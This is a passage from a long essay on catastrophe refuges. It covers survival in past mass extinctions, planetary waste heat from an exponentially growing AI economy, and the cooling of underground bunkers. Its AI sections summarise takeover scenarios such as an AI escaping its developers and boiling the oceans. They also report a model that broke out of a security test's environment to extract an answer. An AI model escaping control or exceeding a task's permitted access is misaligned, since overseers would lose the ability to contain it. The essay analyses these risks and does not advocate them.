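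Animals that could move had a better chance of surviving. *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China* describes sea animals moving towards the poles or into deeper water. On land, four-legged animals seem to have left a belt from about 15° north to 31° south, though researchers disagree about how wide the belt was and how long the animals were absent. Penn's team found that extinction was worst among species from polar seas, because tropical animals could follow warm water towards the poles and polar animals had nowhere cooler to go.

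Some species survived the end-Permian extinction because the climate changed slowly enough for them to move. Most of the extinctions at sea happened within roughly 60,000 years. If the climate warmed by 10°C over that period, a species would have had to move about 25 metres a year on average to stay at the same temperature, and many plants can spread that fast by scattering seeds. The warming may have come in faster bursts, but it was still far slower than the 14°C drop within three years of the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous.

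The best-known survivor on land was *Lystrosaurus*, a stocky plant-eater with two tusks. Botha-Brink and colleagues (2016) examined its bones and found that it often lived 13 or 14 years before the extinction but mostly died at two or three afterwards. It must have bred much younger, and their simulations suggest that this greatly improved its chances of survival. It probably also burrowed. *Dwelling in the Dead Zone* (McLoughlin, Mays and colleagues, 2020) reports burrows cutting through the extinction layer in eastern Australia, in rocks that contain no plant remains except wood and charcoal. Small cynodonts, relatives of the first mammals, probably dug them. Most relatives of *Lystrosaurus* died out, and *The tetrapod fauna of the upper Permian Naobaogou Formation of China* describes *Jimusaria*, from the same group, as a rare survivor.

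Burrows could shelter an animal from the hottest part of the day but not from the whole crisis. *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse* attributes the roughly five million years of heat after the eruptions to the loss of forests, which left too few plants to draw down the carbon dioxide. Some sea life recovered within about a million years, but further bursts of heat then killed it. To survive the whole period, a species needed a place where it could keep feeding and breeding.

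*Refugium amidst ruins* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a refuge on land from the end-Permian mass extinction, based on pollen, plants and animal bones from the Turpan-Hami Basin in Xinjiang. The team concluded that conifer forests and fern fields kept growing there while most marine species died, and that only about a fifth of the local spore and pollen types disappeared. Animals moved in, and a varied community of plants, plant-eaters and predators was living there about 75,000 years after the extinction. Peng and colleagues attribute the refuge to a climate in which rainfall varied only moderately. NIGPAS's *Discovery of a Terrestrial "Noah's Ark" During the End-Permian Mass Extinction* (2025), a statement from the lead researcher's institute, calls the find the first conclusive fossil evidence of a land plant community that came through largely undisturbed.

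Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, but an older dispute affects how unusual the Xinjiang basin was. *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition* argues that plants never suffered a global collapse. If that is right, Xinjiang may have been one of many places where forests lasted. But *Convergent evolution in the late Permian megaphyllous leaves* records the complete loss of a wetland rainforest in southern China and adds newly identified species to the list of those that died out. Plant survival may have varied widely between regions.

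The dating is another weak point. The crisis on land may have begun as much as 750,000 years before the end of the Permian, so the claim that forests in Xinjiang grew through the worst of it depends on correctly matching the region's rocks with others far away.

Peng and colleagues present their work as a guide to where people might survive a future mass extinction. The basin's location is encouraging because it was on the same landmass as the Siberian volcanoes, but the 75,000-year timescale is less so, since it spans about 3,000 human generations.

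### Life on a frozen planet

Ice probably reached the equator at least twice between 717 and 635 million years ago, during periods geologists call Snowball Earth. Most life was microscopic, but some of it needed sunlight, and ice hundreds of metres thick would have kept the sea below in darkness.

Meltwater ponds are one likely place where complex life survived Snowball Earth. Wind-blown dust darkens ice, dark ice absorbs more sunlight, and shallow pools form on the surface even in very cold air. In 2025 Fatima Husain and colleagues published a study of such ponds on the ice shelf near McMurdo station in Antarctica. Every pond they sampled held chemical traces of eukaryotes, organisms with complex cells, such as algae and animals. Neighbouring ponds had different communities, depending largely on how salty the water was. Such ponds could have covered large areas of the Snowball ice, but modern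 ponds can show only that the idea is workable, because organisms can blow in today from unfrozen places.

There may also have been open water. Song and colleagues (2023) described fossil seaweeds that lived near the end of the second freeze in what is now southern China, then well away from the equator. Seaweeds fixed to the seabed need light, so the shallow sea there must have been free of ice at least some of the time.

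While the ice lasted, the organisms in these places fed and reproduced as usual in small habitats. That is probably why they could survive for tens of millions of years. A refuge that runs on stored supplies cannot last that long.

### People and the Toba eruption

Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, produced one of the largest eruptions of the past two million years. The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued in 1998 that the resulting volcanic winter cut humanity to a few thousand people. If so, Toba would be the closest thing to a real test of human refuges.

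Digs in Africa have made that unlikely. Smith and colleagues (2018) found microscopic glass from Toba at two sites near Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, almost 9,000 kilometres from the volcano. People were using a rock shelter there before the glass fell, and they kept using it afterwards, leaving more remains than before. The coast offered shellfish as well as game and edible roots, so a shortage of one food need not have meant a shortage of all of them.

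Kappelman and colleagues (2024) found glass from the Toba eruption at Shinfa-Metema 1, a site beside a seasonal river in north-west Ethiopia. The climate became drier around the time of the eruption, and people ate more fish, probably because the river shrank into pools where fish were easy to catch. Small stone points suggest that they may also have used bows and arrows. When the rains improved, their diet became more like it had been before.

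These sites provide limited evidence. A layer of soil can take decades or centuries to build up, so a famine of three or four years might leave no trace. Groups that died out would also be much harder to find than groups that stayed. And people in southern Africa may have faced milder conditions. Black and colleagues (2021) modelled the eruption and found that cooling probably stayed below 4°C in the Southern Hemisphere, while parts of the Northern Hemisphere may have cooled by up to 10°C. But Petraglia and colleagues (2007) found similar stone tools below and above the Toba ash in southern India, much closer to the volcano.

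The people at these sites survived because humans were spread over a continent and could change what they ate. None of them was living in a refuge in the usual sense.

### Do human refuges have the same strengths?

The small mammals of the Cretaceous relied on dead plant matter. A bunker's grain is also dead plant matter, but in some ways a better supply, because people have selected it, dried it and protected it from rats. For the two dark years after an asteroid impact, 100 people would need only about 48 tonnes of it. The leaf litter that fed worms and mammals has the advantage that forests replace it once light returns. Denkenberger has suggested that people could copy those food chains directly by growing mushrooms on dead trees, which would at least make the stores last longer.

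People also know how to build protection from heat and cold. Half a metre of soil provides it without power, as does the concrete of a Swiss shelter. But an echidna can also lower its body temperature until it needs hardly any food or air. People cannot hibernate, so in a closed bunker they soon need a fan or hand crank to bring in fresh air.

Natural refugia also had numbers on their side. Suppose that a species lives in 1,000 separate places, each with only a one in a hundred chance of coming through. The chance that at least one does is

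1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

If five human refuges each had an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Planning can therefore partly make up for having few refuges, but only if they fail for different reasons. Five bunkers with the same make of air filter, or the same error in their plans, might all fail together. Natural refugia varied by accident. Ponds a short walk apart held different species, and the animals that lived through the asteroid strike were in rivers, burrows, swamps and rock piles. People who build refuges would have to create that variety on purpose, perhaps by using a submarine, a southern island and a mine instead of three similar mines.

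Few human refuges can move. Sea animals at the end of the Permian could drift towards cooler water over thousands of years. A submarine can travel for as long as its food lasts, but a bunker's residents have to stay where they are, as the mammoths of Wrangel Island did.

Body size also counts against humans. An average adult is at least six times heavier than the largest land animals usually counted as survivors of the asteroid. But humans eat a wider range of foods than any dinosaur did, live on every continent and can store five years of food. In a catastrophe that ends within a decade or so, those abilities probably matter more than weight, and a well-prepared refuge should have better odds than any burrow did. The end-Permian heat lasted millions of years, too long for any stockpile to help, and the survivors needed a functioning ecosystem like the one in Xinjiang. An island such as New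 Zealand comes closer to that than a bunker does, provided its climate stays suitable for crops.

In each of these episodes, natural processes eventually eased conditions. Dust and soot fell out of the air. Volcanoes kept adding carbon dioxide to the air until the frozen Earth thawed, and the weathering of rock slowly removed the gas when the planet overheated. The fossil record cannot show how often planets recover this way, because no one would be here to study it if Earth had not recovered. It also contains no case in which the cause of the damage kept growing for as long as it had resources to use.

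## What would an AI economy that never stops growing do to refuges?

An AI economy that never stopped growing would outlast refuges. People in a refuge survive by waiting for conditions outside to improve, but this economy would make those conditions worse every year. After about eight doublings of today's energy use, an economy that ran on sunlight would need nearly all the land on Earth for solar panels. After about ten, one that ran on nuclear power would warm the planet by roughly 11°C with its heat alone. The physics behind these figures is simple, but whether AI systems would push growth that far is much harder to say.

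### Why longer endurance stops helping

A refuge that could last 60 years would outlive the fallout from Jebari's cobalt bomb. But if the danger is an expanding optimizer whose industry doubles every five years, that industry would double 12 times in those 60 years, reaching about 4,000 times its size when the refuge closed.

Extra supplies let residents stay inside longer, but they come out to a worse place. If industry doubles every year, it will be 32 times larger when a group with five years of grain emerges, and about 1,000 times larger when a group with ten years of grain does.

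Even if the economy levelled off at 1,000 times today's energy use, its power stations and factories would keep giving off the same heat for as long as they ran. Soot falls out of the air on its own, but this heating would ease only if the economy shrank, and the residents could do nothing from inside the refuge to bring that about.

### How much heat the planet can shed

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as waste heat. A lorry's fuel warms its engine, its brakes and the air it pushes aside, and a computer chip turns almost all its electricity into heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, so it warms until it radiates enough to balance the added heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025) used this balance in *Waste Heat and Habitability* to work out how long a planet like ours could stay habitable if its energy use kept growing.

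People now use about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet absorbs about 238 watts per square metre from the Sun. A simple version of the balance is

T = 288 × (1 + W/238)^(1/4)

where T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, 288 is today's average (15°C) and W is the waste heat in watts per square metre. The formula assumes that the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength.

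Today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap roughly 70 times as much heat. At 1,000 times today's energy use, W is 40, the bracket comes to 1.168, and its fourth root is about 1.04, so the average temperature rises by about 11°C, to 299 K. At 10,000 times today's use, it rises by about 80°C, to 95°C.

The time it takes to get there is

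years = ln(M) / r

where M is the multiple of today's energy use and r is the yearly growth rate, compounding continuously.

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1°C | 230 | 31 | 7 |
| 500 times | 20 | 6°C | 311 | 41 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11°C | 345 | 46 | 10 |
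| 4,300 times | 170 | 42°C | 418 | 56 | 12 |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80°C | 461 | 61 | 13 |

The growth rate in the 2% column is close to the historical rate for world energy use. Balbi and Lingam mark thresholds at 6, 12 and 42°C of warming. Six degrees is roughly the difference between today's climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. At 12°C, heat and humidity across much of the land where people now live would at times kill even healthy people resting in the shade. At 42°C, the planet would probably begin to lose its water to space. Balbi and Lingam found that growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years.

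The first hundredfold increase warms the planet by only about a degree, and the next hundredfold brings it close to boiling. With yearly doubling, the second increase takes less than seven years. The sea takes time to warm, so temperatures would lag some years behind those in the table.

The formula also underestimates the warming, because warm air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that roughly doubles the warming from small changes. An atmosphere saturated with water vapour can radiate only about 280 watts per square metre to space, however hot the surface gets. Sunlight and a thousandfold increase in waste heat together come to 278. The true limit is somewhat higher because the real atmosphere has dry regions that let more heat out. But if economic growth pushed the total far past that limit, the surface would keep heating until the oceans evaporated.

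### Sixty-seven years to boiling

The best-known estimate for AI comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin. They calculated that at 15% growth a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years.

The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, which was about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith applied it to the world's total energy use, 633 exajoules a year. They also started from the temperature the Earth would have with no greenhouse effect, about 255 K.

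The two choices have opposite effects on the estimate. With the greenhouse effect at its present strength, the time to boiling falls from 67 years to 62. If only the data centres grow at 15%, starting from their actual share of about a quarter of one per cent of all energy use, boiling comes about 40 years later, roughly a century from now. On the data-centre figures, even 11°C of warming is about 85 years away, so 67 years is not the upper bound that *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, calls it. The post is right that people would die well before the surface reached 100°C, but its high starting figure for energy use more than offsets this.

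None of these is a forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith want to show how quickly steady growth can use up even a huge resource. They estimate that seawater holds enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years, but in their simulation growing demand exhausts it by 2200. The heat would have boiled the planet decades earlier, so the fuel would run out too late to save anyone.

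### What running on sunlight would change

Solar panels mostly use light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so releasing that energy as heat in a data centre instead of a field hardly changes the total heat the planet absorbs. Panels do add some heat because they are darker than the sand, grass or snow beneath them. If they covered all the land, they would absorb roughly 8 extra watts per square metre averaged over the globe, enough for 2 or 3°C of warming. Even a planet that reflected no sunlight would warm by only about 27°C by the same formula, a limit that does not apply to heat from nuclear fuel.

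A growing solar-powered economy would threaten refuges by covering the land with panels. At an average of 185 watts of sunlight per square metre of ground and 20% efficiency, meeting today's energy use would take about 540,000 square kilometres of panels packed edge to edge, roughly the area of France. After energy use had doubled five times, the panels would cover 12% of the world's land, which could all be desert. After eight doublings they would cover 93%. The panels would take sunlight that crops need, so people would starve while the weather was still bearable.

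Covering the sea as well would allow nearly two more doublings. It would add little heat, because the sea is already dark, but it would shade the plankton that feed almost all marine life. A submarine crew could then find no fields on their port island and no fish around it.

The sunlight reaching Earth therefore cannot power much more than a thousandfold increase. Beyond that, an expanding optimizer would have to burn fuel, which adds heat, or collect its energy in space. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, panels cover the land in about 2100, with fusion growing alongside. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how AI might speed up the growth of knowledge, calls carbon-free power only a "temporary palliative" because further growth would heat the air anyway.

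### Rock, water and air

Heat and shade would affect the whole planet, but mining would reach some refuges sooner than others. People extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. After ten doublings, that would amount to a quarter of a metre of rock from every part of the Earth's land each year, and after 13 doublings to two metres. Digging at that average rate would not reach a bunker 100 metres down for some time, but mining is concentrated where there is ore, and some open pits are already about a kilometre deep. Hanson's idea of hiding a refuge deep in a mine suits a nuclear war much better than an economy that needs ever more metal.

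Industry could take a refuge's fresh water long before the climate changed much. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries off about 2.4 megajoules. An economy that got rid of all its waste heat this way would need about 260 cubic kilometres of water a year at today's size. Between its seventh and eighth doublings, it would need the whole flow of the world's rivers. Industry on that scale would presumably use seawater where it could, but inland, pumping water to cool factories or drain mines could lower the water table below a refuge's well.

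How the air changes would depend on the fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith count about 21 trillion tonnes of coal in the ground, far more than anybody could mine profitably now. Burning it all would release some 55 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 17 times what the air holds today. If half of that stayed in the air, it would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, on top of the warming from waste heat. The burning would use up only about 3% of the oxygen, so people could still breathe the air if they could survive the heat. Bunkers could cope with dust and fumes for as long as their filters lasted.

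### Could industry really double every year?

Nobody has built an automated economy, so the case for yearly doubling rests on calculation. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a country gains little from extra factories if it has nobody to staff them, so it consumes most of what it makes. If AI could do any job that people do remotely, Binder argues, it could also operate robots, and factories could then build their own workforce.

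Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system could copy itself if robots and chips replaced the workers. Physical output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. These estimates assume 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

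Growth would be slower at the start, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If each later doubling took one year, the first ten doublings would take about 14 years in total. If each took two years, which is closer to his estimate for an economy that gave up fossil fuels, the total would be about 22 years.

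In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discuss the case for much faster growth. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They consider doubling times as short as a week for physical industry. Weekly doubling is possible for living things, since duckweed can double in a few days, but duckweed only has to make more duckweed, while an industry also needs mines, chip factories and power lines.

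*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the bleakest picture. In its story, an AI called Sable escapes its developers. As The Spectator retells it, solar cells darken the sky and crops fail, then tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. A one-kilowatt generator that doubled hourly would reach 1,000 times today's world energy use in under two days. Bacteria can double faster than that with enough food, but nobody knows how to build a fusion reactor that small, let alone one that copies itself. The book's wider argument doesn't depend on these generators, only on a system that has no concern for people and can always find a use for more energy.

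Binder's calculation supports the first few doublings much better than the tenth, because it describes an economy with plenty of empty land, good ore and cool water. He estimates that everyone could live like a wealthy American with a little over ten times today's physical output. That is three or four doublings, and if energy use rose in proportion, the waste heat would warm the planet by a tenth or two of a degree. People who ran the economy for their own benefit could stop there. Rapid growth endangers refuges if the economy's controller can do without a habitable Earth, or if rivals each fear falling behind. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive.

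### What might slow it down

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time at about three years across all types of robot, far slower than yearly doubling. Humanoid robot production doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. The supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a joint slowly and accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but it would have to rise a great deal to supply the tens of millions of robots that Binder's build-out needs within a few years.

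Binder replies that a shortage of this kind delays growth without ending it. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, people freed from those 19 can do the last one, and output can grow twentyfold before the world runs out of workers. He expects regulation to slow growth too, but thinks some country would eventually allow the robots because the profits would be so large. This last claim is weaker than his arithmetic, because countries do refrain from some profitable things and he doesn't estimate how hard a ban would be to enforce.

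Delay matters less to people inside a refuge than to people outside. Even if the economy takes three years to double, ten doublings take only 30 years. Governments might use that time to change course, but a group sealed in a bunker cannot.

Nachtrieb and Smith mention other brakes, including rising electricity prices, a shortage of new text for training AI models and more efficient chips. Efficiency helps less than it seems to, because a thousandfold improvement in computing per watt would postpone a given level of waste heat by just ten doublings, and by fewer if the savings encouraged more computing.

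According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century because the economy is too far from them. The review's examples include the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The planet's ability to shed heat is a much nearer limit. At ten doublings away, it would not stop a boom from starting, but on Binder's schedule an economy would reach it in about two decades.

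### Would heat stop the machines first?

Heat harms machines too. Solar panels lose roughly 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming, power stations lose efficiency as their cooling water warms, and chips need somewhere cooler to send their heat. An expanding optimizer that maximized only its own output would therefore have a reason to stop heating the planet at some point.

That point would probably come far too late for people. With 12°C of warming, a solar panel would lose about 5% of its output, while the heat would at times be deadly in much of the inhabited world. Many chips run at 60 to 80°C, and engineers cool some of them with water at 45°C. Machines could keep working through 20 or 30°C of average warming, and longer near the poles. People in a sealed refuge would have to keep it cool as the ground around it got hotter. A limit set to protect the machines would leave the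 planet at whatever temperature they worked best in.

### Industry that moves into space

Balbi and Lingam describe three ways for a growing technological species to end up: it dies out, slows down or moves its industry into space. The third has real advantages for the industry. On Earth all the waste heat has to leave through one planet's surface, whereas in orbit each new collector can bring its own radiator. Nachtrieb and Smith call space solar power the obvious next step, and note that companies including SpaceX already plan data centres in orbit. (Blue Origin, where Smith works, sells rockets.)

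An AI could expand into space and still use up the Earth's resources. In a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that an AI would get started in space slightly earlier if it first used up the easily available energy on the Earth's surface. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's larger supply of energy does not protect the biosphere.

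If industry doubles every year, an AI that builds up to 1,000 times today's level on Earth before expanding into space gains about seven years over one that stops at ten times. Seven years is almost nothing compared with the billions of years that the Sun will shine, and a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* calls the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error that even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh. But seven years could decide a contest between rival AI systems, because the one with that head start would be about 100 times larger. An AI with no competitors would have much less reason to hurry, and refuges would be safer from it.

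Enough industry in space could also harm the Earth. A shell of solar collectors around the Sun would block the light that crops need unless its builder left a gap. Leaving one would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but whether the builder did so would depend on whether it cared about people at all.

### A goal that can be satisfied

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some AI goals to hunger, which stops driving a person to look for food once they have eaten enough. Training may leave a system with an unintended goal, such as getting a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could satisfy that goal at little cost, which would remove the system's reason to get around their control. If such goals are common, most AI systems might never want much of Earth's energy, let alone another planet's. According to the essay,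 however, the method will not scale indefinitely and may fail once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons to doubt that AI growth would stop on its own. An easygoing AI is less profitable, so companies would replace it with a more persistent one. A lazy AI might build an energetic successor to do its work. And if training produces a jumble of many goals, at least one of them will probably benefit from a little more energy, however much the system already has. The online supplement to his book with Soares, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, adds that people are no different, since we would happily keep filling galaxies with flourishing civilizations.

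Yudkowsky's main evidence is weaker than his reasoning. During a security test, the program that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way into the system that hosted the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. He also cites Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn but stops at checkmate. These examples show that a capable system can be relentless in pursuing a task, but not that it will look for more to do afterwards.

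The replacement argument is harder to answer because it works even if most AI systems are easily satisfied. If 99% of AI-run industry stopped growing at ten times today's size and the other 1% kept doubling every year, that 1% would overtake the rest in less than seven years, unless the satisfied systems or the people in charge of them stopped it.

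## Could a sealed refuge stay cool on a much hotter planet?

A refuge a few hundred metres underground could stay cool for a century or more after the surface became too hot for people, if its occupants used little power. Surface heat would take that long to reach it because rock conducts heat so slowly. The rock would carry away the refuge's own heat just as slowly, so an indoor farm would soon make it unbearably hot unless the builders spread the farm's heat through many kilometres of tunnel or pumped it elsewhere.

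If industrial waste heat or some other cause raised the average surface temperature to 60°C or 100°C, whether people could live underground would depend on how much heat they can bear, how much they produce and where that heat can go.

### How hot is too hot for a person?

A resting adult gives off about 117 watts of heat. Someone weighing 75 kilograms who could shed none of it would warm by about 1.6°C an hour and could die within a few hours. In cool air, most of the heat leaves directly through the skin, which is at about 35°C. In air hotter than that, the body can lose heat only by evaporating sweat, and sweat evaporates slowly when the air is humid.

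Wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, is what a thermometer shows with a wet cloth around its bulb. One of the most-cited limits for survival is six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, when sweating no longer cools the body. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* traces this limit to Sherwood and Huber. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* notes that it applies only to an average-sized adult who sits still, wears nothing and is fully used to heat.

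The limit measured in laboratory tests is lower. Researchers at Penn State found that young, healthy people could no longer keep their body temperature steady once the wet-bulb temperature passed about 31°C. In the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*, 12 volunteers were asked to sit for nine hours in air at 42°C and 57% humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C. Their body temperatures rose without levelling off, and many could not finish.

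These tests measure the point at which the body starts to overheat, which comes before death. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates that people in very humid shade could survive six hours at wet-bulb temperatures up to about a degree below the old 35°C limit. In hot, dry air the limit falls to about 26°C for young adults and 22°C for older ones, because people cannot sweat fast enough. In the simulations in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, people in air at 50°C or hotter could not keep their body temperature steady for six hours at any humidity, even if they did very little. If the surface were at 60°C, people without cooled suits could therefore make only short trips outside.

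A refuge has to be bearable for years, so heat limits based on six hours of exposure are too generous. Filingeri and Koch Esteves calculate in *How hot is too hot for people* (2025) that someone sitting quietly in trousers and a long-sleeved shirt stops being comfortable above about 26°C at 50% humidity. A crowded refuge would be more humid, and people would have to work in it.

### Four days in a mine shelter

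The best experiments on heat in small sealed refuges come from coal mining. American regulations require underground coal mines to have refuges where trapped miners can breathe for 96 hours. The apparent temperature inside, which combines heat and humidity, must not exceed 35°C, a limit the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended in 2007.

Nobody had a standard way to check whether a refuge met the temperature limit. *Investigation of Temperature Rise in Mobile Refuge Alternatives* (Yantek, 2014) explains that the calculations behind the first approvals treated the mine as an infinite heat sink, able to absorb any amount of heat without warming up. If the mine did warm up, the refuges would get hotter than their makers had calculated.

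*Temperature and Humidity Rise for 23-Person Tent-Type Mobile Refuge Alternative* (Yan, Yantek and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of an inflatable shelter in NIOSH's experimental mine in Pittsburgh. The shelter gave each person about 2.4 cubic metres, almost the same as a full Swiss shelter. To simulate the occupants, the team used 23 steel drums, each fitted with heaters that gave off 117 watts and a device that released 1.3 litres of water a day as vapour. They added 27.5 watts per drum for the heat that lithium hydroxide gives off as it absorbs carbon dioxide, bringing the total to 3.3 kilowatts. They also cut the area off from the mine's ventilation, as an accident might.

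Over 96 hours the air in the tent warmed by 9.4°C, mostly on the first day, and its humidity rose to about 94%. The surface of the mine floor under the tent warmed by 6.1°C and the rock 61 centimetres down by 1.9°C, but the temperature 1.2 metres down did not change. Mining Engineering's *MME Technical-Paper Abstracts* (2020) reports similar results for a ten-person tent and a six-person metal refuge. In all three tests the surrounding rock and air warmed, so a mine is not an infinite heat sink.

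The starting temperature matters a lot. At 94% humidity, air at about 28°C already has an apparent temperature of 35°C. If the tent always warmed by 9.4°C, conditions inside would exceed the limit in any mine that started above about 19°C. Mine operators could compensate by letting fewer people into each refuge. For a long stay, 28°C is a reasonable ceiling for humid air, and people doing physical work would need it cooler.

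In their 1958 *Engineering Manual for Protective Construction* for the US Army, Peavy, Robinson and Dill expected people cut off in a disaster for about a week to face 29 to 32°C at nearly 100% humidity. They judged this endurable, although the top of that range is above the Penn State limit. They also suggested that people in extreme heat lie on the bare rock, which would help as long as the rock was cooler than they were.

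### How much heat the rock can take

Peavy and colleagues estimated heat loss by treating each underground room as a sphere or a long cylinder, whichever fitted better. The sphere is the simpler case. Once temperatures have settled, the same amount of heat crosses every imaginary shell of rock around the chamber. A shell of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the temperature falls by Q / (4πkr²) for each metre outwards, where Q is the heat in watts and k is the rock's conductivity. Adding up that fall from the wall of the chamber to the distant rock gives

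Q = 4πkRΔT

where R is the chamber's radius and ΔT is how much cooler the distant rock is than the chamber. Take a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, which is typical of hard rock, a radius of 10 metres and rock 10°C cooler. The chamber loses about 3.8 kilowatts, which is the body heat of 32 resting people with no machines at all. With the 2.5 watts that Peavy and colleagues used for their rock, the number falls to 27.

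The rock absorbs far more heat at first, while the layer next to the wall is still cool. The extra is given by

Q = 4πkRΔT × (1 + R / √(πκt))

where t is the time in seconds and κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how fast heat spreads through it. For most rock κ is about one millionth of a square metre per second.

| Time since people moved in | Heat the rock absorbs | Resting people |
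|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 40 kW | 341 |
| 1 month | 17 kW | 145 |
| 1 year | 7.6 kW | 65 |
| 10 years | 5.0 kW | 42 |
| 100 years | 4.1 kW | 35 |
| Indefinitely | 3.8 kW | 32 |

A trial lasting a few days would therefore make a bunker look about ten times better at shedding heat than it really is.

A hundred people in a simple bunker would give off about 12 kilowatts of heat, and the 20 kilowatts its equipment uses would also end up as heat, for a total of about 32. Drawing in one cubic metre of outside air per person per hour would add only about a kilowatt if the air were dry and at 60°C, but about eight if it were saturated at that temperature, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. At 100°C and normal pressure, saturated air would be all steam, with no oxygen in it.

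A compact chamber of 10,000 cubic metres, enough for those 100 people, would lose only about 5 kilowatts to rock 10°C cooler. A long tunnel does much better because it touches more rock. Its heat loss after a time t is roughly

Q = 4πkLΔT / ln(2.25κt / R²)

where L is its length. The same 10,000 cubic metres, dug as a tunnel 5 metres wide and 510 metres long, would lose almost 30 kilowatts even after 60 years. That nearly covers the whole 32, so builders could solve much of the heat problem with the shape of the refuge, at the cost of a longer tunnel to dig and maintain.

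An indoor farm would add far more heat, since growing food for 100 people takes roughly a megawatt of power. By the same formula, shedding that much heat into the rock would require 17 kilometres of tunnel. If the farm were in the 510-metre tunnel with no other cooling, the surface of the rock would warm by about 14°C in a day.

The US Navy faced a similar heat load on a shorter timescale. In *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources* (1973), Garg, an engineer at the Naval Civil Engineering Laboratory, studied how to run a sealed underground generator during a nuclear attack. A 300-kilowatt diesel engine gives off about a megawatt of waste heat, which Garg proposed to carry in steam pipes at 100°C through a block of packed soil beside the plant. A run of one to three weeks would need 16 to 20 kilometres of pipe, or about half as much in soil chosen for its high thermal conductivity.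 Garg concluded that the idea might be practical over "limited durations", and doubted that anyone would design an emergency plant to run much longer than three weeks.

Garg also mentioned an earlier test of rock as a heat sink, which caused severe structural damage as the rock heated up and took in moisture. A refuge would have to avoid heating the rock that holds up its roof.

Heat also builds up under cities over decades. According to the geoscience magazine Eos, Alessandro Rotta Loria of Northwestern University put 150 temperature sensors in and under the Chicago Loop, the city's business district. Basements, car parks and railway tunnels there have been leaking heat into the ground, and in places the clay 10 metres down reaches 25°C, compared with around 15°C at 23 metres. The heat has probably moved the soil by a few millimetres, though not enough to endanger the buildings. Anyone planning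 several refuges close together would need to allow for them heating one another.

### How fast the surface heat comes down

Heat from above spreads downwards over a distance of roughly √(κt). That is about 6 metres in a year and 56 metres in a century, so the distance grows only tenfold when the time grows a hundredfold. If the surface suddenly warms by a fixed amount, the share of the rise that has reached a depth z is

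erfc(z / (2√(κt)))

where erfc is a standard function that falls from one towards zero as the number in brackets grows. At 100 metres, about a fifth of the rise arrives within a century. With the surface up from 15°C to 60°C, the rock there would be about 9°C warmer. Going ten times deeper would delay the same share by a factor of 100, to 10,000 years.

The Earth's heat limits how deep a refuge can go. In most places the rock gets 25 to 30°C hotter with each kilometre of depth. Peavy and colleagues noted that some mining companies were already refrigerating deep mines to keep workers alive. The next table assumes an average surface temperature of 15°C today, a rise of 25°C per kilometre and a ceiling of 28°C inside the refuge. The heat loss is the long-run figure for a chamber with a 10-metre radius.

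| Depth | Rock today | Heat loss today | Rock reaches 28°C if the surface jumps to 60°C | If it jumps to 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 16°C | 4.6 kW | 12 years | 7 years |
| 100 m | 18°C | 4.0 kW | 110 years | 70 years |
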